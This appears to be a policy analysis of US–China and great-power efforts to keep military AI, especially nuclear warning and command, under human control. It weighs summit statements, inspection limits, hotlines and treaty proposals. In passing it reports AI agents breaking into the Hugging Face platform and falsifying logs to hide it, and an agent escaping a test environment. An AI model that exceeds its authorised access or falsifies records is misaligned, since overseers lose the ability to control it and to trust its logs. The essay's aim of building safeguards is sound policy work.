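The Lima sentence is the best documented, because the White House published it and an official Chinese summary echoed it, as BusinessLIVE (2024) reports. Little negotiation preceded it. Official talks on nuclear arms had resumed briefly and then stalled, and the first formal US–China talks on AI, in Geneva in May 2024, apparently did not cover nuclear decisions. The two governments could probably agree on the sentence because it required neither to change anything.

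Leaders can evidently agree on something that the first official accounts of their meeting leave out. CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* notes that neither government's account of the May 2026 summit in Beijing explicitly mentioned the competition over technology. Yet Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that within days a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, confirmed that the presidents had agreed to open a dialogue on AI.

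The Washington summit gave the dialogue a name, the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", and a November deadline for its next exchange. The White House announcement, quoted in War on the Rocks (2026), an American security magazine, also included a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". The magazine takes the sentence about keeping AI under human control from the Chinese account. Xi used similar words at the White House about "the development of AI", according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). This wording expresses a hope about the technology as a whole, closer to the fear of an AI system escaping its makers' control than to a rule about who may order a strike. It keeps the phrase "human control" from Lima but drops the specific decision to which the phrase had applied.

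The governments could not agree on what to call the technology. Trump wrote that Xi seemed to like the term "super intelligence". Mint's *US-China AI hotline* reports that Beijing neither confirmed nor denied this, and said only that it "respects the US side's wording". The name could matter because researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than people, whereas the Trump administration applies it to AI in general. If a later government read the term literally, a promise about superintelligence would not cover a simpler program, such as one that distinguishes a rocket plume from sunlight.

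After Shenzhen, Bessent made the strongest claim. He told the television channel CNBC on 20 November that humans should "always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He also said that both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The second promise is much narrower, because "any military decisions" would include a drone's choice of a single vehicle. A general who orders an air campaign would satisfy the second promise even if software then picked every target. "Involved" is also weaker than "control", since an officer who only reads out a computer's order is involved in it but doesn't control it.

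On either wording, the promise covers conventional war, which Lima did not. It does not cover the warnings and intelligence that lead to an operation, and it is unclear whether a cyberattack on a radar network would count as major. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how the arrangement would work or how anyone would monitor it. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a research institute in Washington, warned in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that without defined limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations.

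VOA reports that no written statement released after the talks included the agreement Bessent described. The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports that Xi called on both countries to ensure that AI "always remains under human control", but it does not mention military decisions. According to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), Trump told reporters that he and Xi would do "some joint guardrails, the two of us", and gave no details.

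China's account of the meeting does not confirm Bessent's version, though China may have confirmed it elsewhere. After what happened in May, that omission alone is not a good reason to dismiss his version, and he was in the room for at least the start of the meeting. But Xi may have made or accepted a general remark about human control that Bessent then described in his own terms. One side's spoken summary is poor evidence of what the other side would recognise as a breach.

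On the same day, Xi, Trump and the Russian president, Vladimir Putin, issued a joint declaration. Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) gives the full text, which has four points and does not mention AI. In the fourth, the leaders reaffirm that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought" and promise a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing proliferation. They set no date for the dialogue, and The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* reports that Putin said nobody would be forced to comply with the declaration. Russia's agreement to such talks is still of some interest because, by one reading of its March report, it had put them aside within the group of five nuclear-weapon states.

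### The dialogue and the officials who run it

By early December the US–China dialogue had produced few public results. The September exchange on AI took place during trade consultations, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). In a November speech shortly before Shenzhen, Bessent said he expected the two countries to compare ways of testing advanced models before release and of "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology", as quoted in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from Sputnik, a Russian state outlet. Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* adds that he planned to advance the dialogue in Shenzhen. There appears to be no public record of a formal session in November or of an agreed procedure for the incident channel. The presidents' own conversation may have served as the promised exchange.

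Nuclear command may not be on the agenda. In September, Bessent suggested discussing AI agents that nobody can control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state groups, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. Both governments fear these dangers, and they can discuss them without revealing anything about their own nuclear forces.

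The choice of officials also suggests this. In May a centre at Fudan University relayed a *Wall Street Journal* report that Bessent would lead the dialogue, and in September he met Vice Premier He Lifeng at a bank's offices in New York. In Beijing, however, the Foreign Ministry's Department of Arms Control handles military AI, along with nuclear weapons, missiles and non-proliferation, according to The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*. Washington has no equivalent office, and the National Security Council, the State Department, the Pentagon and other agencies each handle part of the subject.

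If a Chinese arms-control diplomat proposed that an officer must see both satellite and radar data before software merges them, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent could not answer, because the Treasury runs no warning centre. The State Department could negotiate the wording, but the Pentagon would have to check whether its systems complied, and the White House would have to settle any dispute between the two departments. The Chinese diplomat would find it easier to draft the proposal but no easier to guarantee China's compliance, because the Central Military Commission, not the Foreign Ministry, commands China's nuclear forces. China's arrangement gives other governments a clear contact, but that person may know little about the software.

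Leaving the dialogue to economic officials also ties it to the dispute over chip exports. On 16 November, three days before the presidents met, the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced AI chips, including those in overseas data centres. China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. If the dispute worsens, either side could suspend the AI talks in protest, even though checking a missile warning is unrelated to chip exports.

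Still, China has its own reasons to keep talking. A contributor to DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a Stanford University forum, writes that Beijing worries about American companies building powerful cyber tools that China cannot buy but that could be used against its networks. It therefore has an incentive to support common practices on cyberattacks and crisis communication, even as it hopes AI agents will help it overtake the United States.

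The five nuclear-weapon states' P5 Process is better suited to nuclear questions because its officials already work on them. Its closed meetings may also allow officials to admit doubts about their own systems, but outsiders cannot tell whether they have discussed AI at all. Nikita Gryazin argues in *Beyond the Rome Declaration*, a 2026 European Leadership Network commentary, that the five should adopt a common agenda on human control, communication about incidents and the treatment of AI-generated assessments in warning systems. Unless Russia changes its position on risk reduction in this group, the other four would have to start without it. India and Pakistan would be absent in any case.

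### Why software is hard to inspect

Arms control has mostly dealt with physical objects. A missile silo takes months to build, and satellites can photograph it. Under New START, the US–Russian treaty that expired in February 2026, inspectors could visit bases and check how many warheads a missile carried. Satellite photographs can't show what software a server is running, and the same server can run a permitted program one day and a forbidden one the next. War on the Rocks adds that AI's many civilian and military uses make cheating harder to detect and governments less willing to disclose what they have.

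Suppose a state secretly runs a forbidden program on one day in ten. If inspectors made 18 surprise visits a year, the maximum under New START, and always recognised the program, they would have about an 85% chance of catching it at least once (1 − 0.9¹⁸). But if the host had a day's notice and needed only an hour to switch programs, the chance would fall almost to zero, whereas a missile silo could not be filled in that quickly.

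Cryptography could help a little. A hash is a short code calculated from a program's files, and it changes if anyone alters even one character. The host could give inspectors the hash without showing them the program, and they could later check that the files were still the same. A match would not prove that the warning centre used those files, or show what the program did. Every legitimate repair or retraining of a model would also produce a new hash.

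Human control also depends partly on whether officers have time to judge an alert. An inspector might find an approved program, an officer at the desk and a button marked "reject", and still not know whether the officer would have ten seconds or ten minutes in a real alarm. Computer logs could show how long officers spent on each alert and how often they refused one, but they would also show how often the system raises false alarms and which events confuse it, which would help an attacker. Logs can also be falsified. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in 2026 and tried to conceal this by falsifying logs.

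The main obstacle to verification is that an inspection thorough enough to prove that people control a warning system could also reveal to a rival how to attack without triggering it.

### Is it better to keep a rival guessing?

Governments have a legitimate reason to stay vague about their procedures, since an attacker who knew them could plan around them. For example, an attacker who knew that an officer needed four minutes to compare two sensor reports could try to destroy the command centre in that time, or jam one sensor so that the reports never matched. Some doubt about automation might even strengthen deterrence, because killing a country's leaders would no longer seem a reliable way to prevent retaliation.

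But an uncertain rival may plan for the worst. Suppose State A says nothing about how it would retaliate, and State B thinks there is a 20% chance that the response would be automatic. In peacetime, State B may do nothing. In a crisis, its generals might argue for disabling State A's command network before a false alarm could trigger a launch, or might put their own missiles on alert. State A would see these preparations and become more suspicious.

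The Pentagon believes that China is probably preparing to launch on warning, and China has not explained what its new silos are for. The Pentagon may be right, but if it is wrong, China's silence has encouraged American officers to plan against a posture that does not exist.

No one has measured how much ambiguity deters or how much it frightens, and no government could safely test this. Secrecy seems most useful for locations, alarm thresholds and timings, and least useful for the fact that a person checks warnings. Disclosing that fact would reassure a nervous rival, and a deliberate attacker has to expect retaliation whether or not anyone checks. The argument for secrecy is stronger for the length of the check, because publishing it would help an attacker as well as reassure other governments.

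### Statements, definitions and tests

Even without inspections, states can take confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps to reduce the risk of misreading each other. Most proposals for AI and nuclear weapons are of this kind, and they differ in how much states would reveal.

| Proposal | What it could show | What it would expose |
|---|---|---|
| Published doctrine | What a government promises, and when the wording changes | Very little, if it omits thresholds and timings |
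| Shared glossary | Whether governments mean the same thing | Almost nothing |
| List of functions closed to AI | Which uses a government has ruled out | Where people slow the process down |
| Exchange of testing standards | Which faults each side looks for | Weaknesses, if it includes results |
| Incident hotline | That a government claims an event was an accident | That its software failed, and perhaps how |
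| Red lines around nuclear command | That both governments reject a type of attack | Possibly which systems belong to nuclear command |
| Treaty | That a state accepts a legal duty | Little without inspections; perhaps the warning software with them |

Publishing doctrine, which Resolution 80/23 requests, is the easiest step for states. Rivals will not rely on it for much, because they cannot tell a false promise from a true one by reading it. But within a state's own military, an officer who distrusts a new program can refuse to use it and cite the published rule.

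Kimball wants military officials to report regularly on their use of AI-assisted tools in nuclear operations, with independent audits. An American auditor with a security clearance could examine the software without showing it to China, then publish a single sentence on whether the armed forces were following the rule. The value of that statement would depend on the auditor's independence, and Beijing would probably struggle to name an auditor whom Washington believed.

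A shared glossary would address a problem that the summits have made worse. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University wants the United States and China to define "meaningful human control" together, so that they cannot use identical language to justify different degrees of machine autonomy. The word "meaningful" may not be worth negotiating over, because Washington prefers "appropriate" judgement and Beijing speaks only of "human control". The two governments could drop it and instead define the terms Bessent used. They would need to say what makes an operation major, whether a cyberattack can be one, and what a person must do to be "involved". None of this is secret. If they could not agree on the answers, that would at least show that the Shenzhen understanding had much less substance than Bessent suggested.

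A rival could learn from a list of functions closed to AI where people check the software, but not what the software can do. It still could not verify that AI was being kept out of those functions. Some of these limits can be built into the systems themselves, though, and Kimball proposes technical talks on automated "firebreaks" that would block AI-enabled actions leading to nuclear escalation.

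Gryazin also recommends several layers of firebreaks to keep AI tools from reaching data and functions outside their authorised role. He cites an OpenAI agent that escaped a test environment and reached outside infrastructure. He accepts that this does not show that a language model could penetrate nuclear command, but thinks assurances about a model's behaviour are not enough. Engineers could compare firebreak designs without disclosing where they had installed them. However, firebreaks would not stop a leader from believing a mistaken assessment. To address that risk, Gryazin says leaders must at least know when AI has produced an assessment, be able to challenge its assumptions and stated confidence, and have the authority and time to disregard it.

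Bessent's plan for the dialogue already includes exchanges on testing, although he was speaking of advanced models in general. Each country would benefit if the other's warning software raised fewer false alarms. They could swap invented test cases, such as sunlight on high clouds or a training tape loaded by mistake, and keep the results to themselves. This would show whether the two sides had thought of the same dangers, but not whether their software had passed. The proposal will meet resistance in Washington. Trump said after the September summit, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other", as quoted in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. That is a sensible objection to sharing a model's design, but it hardly applies to sharing test cases.

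### Hotlines for AI incidents

The incident channel is the only one of these proposals that the United States and China have formally agreed to set up. Before they can use it, they have to decide what counts as an incident. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that an AI agent's unauthorised access to websites in either country would probably trigger its use. He said both governments would first need to make their own companies report serious incidents, then agree on a threshold for telling each other. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a research institute in Washington, expects them to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson says news of an incident affecting nuclear command should quickly reach both leaders.

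Jiang wants a separate military hotline because automated cyber defences could trigger each other faster than people can intervene. One country's software might respond to suspicious activity on its network, and the other country might mistake the response for an attack and retaliate. At the Washington summit, the two governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces, which could provide for such a hotline.

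The Cold War record is encouraging. War on the Rocks recounts that the United States and the Soviet Union opened a hotline in 1963, after the Cuban Missile Crisis, and that Washington used it during the Arab–Israeli wars of 1967 and 1973 to prevent miscalculation. In 1987 they agreed to set up Nuclear Risk Reduction Centres, which also took on cyber crises in 2013. But such arrangements are easy to abandon. In 2023 Russia announced it would stop sharing information about its armed forces under the Vienna Document, a European agreement on military transparency.

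The US–China record is worse. In February 2023 Chinese officials refused to answer American calls about a suspected spy balloon. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University, quoted in The Straits Times, explains that nobody in the Chinese system wants to speak to the United States until the leadership has decided on a response, which "may take days if not longer". A hotline cannot work with such delays when events unfold in minutes. The governments could authorise duty officers in advance to tell the other side, in one fixed message, that an operation was unintended and under investigation.

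The country under attack may not believe even a prompt message, since a government that had ordered the attack would also want to call it an accident. Suppose the country thinks accident and attack equally likely. If an innocent government would claim an accident 95% of the time and a guilty one 80% of the time, the claim raises the probability of an accident only from 50% to about 54%. If 90% of innocent governments and 10% of guilty ones would also send the technical data needed to stop the program, receiving both the claim and the data raises the probability to 90%. These figures are invented, but they suggest that the channel should carry technical data as well as diplomatic assurances. Such data would reveal how the software worked, and Triolo expects that how long the channel lasts will depend on how well the two sides protect sensitive information.

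### Red lines and a treaty

Sisson and Jiang published their proposals in September 2026, shortly before the Washington summit. Both take part in a dialogue on AI and national security that Brookings and Tsinghua University have run since 2019. Neither government has publicly endorsed the proposals.

Sisson wants only humans to have the authority to start AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. Jiang would forbid AI to decide on nuclear use or to attack nuclear command systems on its own, and would add protections for energy, finance and healthcare. A cyberattack on a warning network could look like preparation for a first strike, even if no person had ordered it. Both proposals address this danger, which no other understanding between the two governments covers.

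A victim would find it very hard to tell whether an attacker had broken a rule against autonomous cyberattacks. Investigators might trace malicious code to a Chinese or American agency, but they could not tell from the code whether an officer or a program had launched it. The rule also seems to allow the same attack when a person orders it. It could even make an accident more dangerous, because a victim who trusted the rule would assume that any attack was deliberate.

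A ban on all cyberattacks against nuclear command, whether a person or a machine starts them, would be simpler to apply, since any destructive intrusion would break it. Governments may not accept it, because many command systems also serve conventional war, which makes them attractive targets. To benefit from the ban, a state would also have to tell its rival roughly which systems to avoid. It could name broad categories, such as early-warning satellites, without identifying particular networks.

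The most ambitious proposal comes from the Rome Declaration of 16 July 2026, which Nobel laureates, scientists, policymakers and religious leaders adopted at an assembly on AI and nuclear war. According to Gryazin, it calls for a treaty "prohibiting the reckless integration of artificial intelligence" into nuclear command, control and launch systems. It also calls for meaningful human control, longer decision times and crisis communication.

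A treaty would bind its members and would be harder to abandon quietly than a summit statement. But the word "reckless" leaves the main dispute unresolved, since every government will consider its own integration of AI careful. A treaty could list forbidden functions instead, but verifying compliance would then involve all the problems of inspecting software. War on the Rocks argues that the great powers have little interest in new arms control agreements of any kind, and that uncertainty about AI's military value makes them even less willing to accept limits. Gryazin believes the treaty deserves serious consideration but would let confidence-building measures proceed in the meantime.

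The declaration's request for fail-safe reviews is more practical. In such a review, a state examines whether AI could help someone take control of its nuclear forces or manipulate them. Gryazin proposes that reviewers also test whether corrupted data could mislead the system and whether people could still interrupt it, and that they repeat the review as the technology changes. A government could conduct the review alone and keep every finding secret. Its rivals would learn only that a review had taken place, but they would still be safer if it led engineers to repair a fault.
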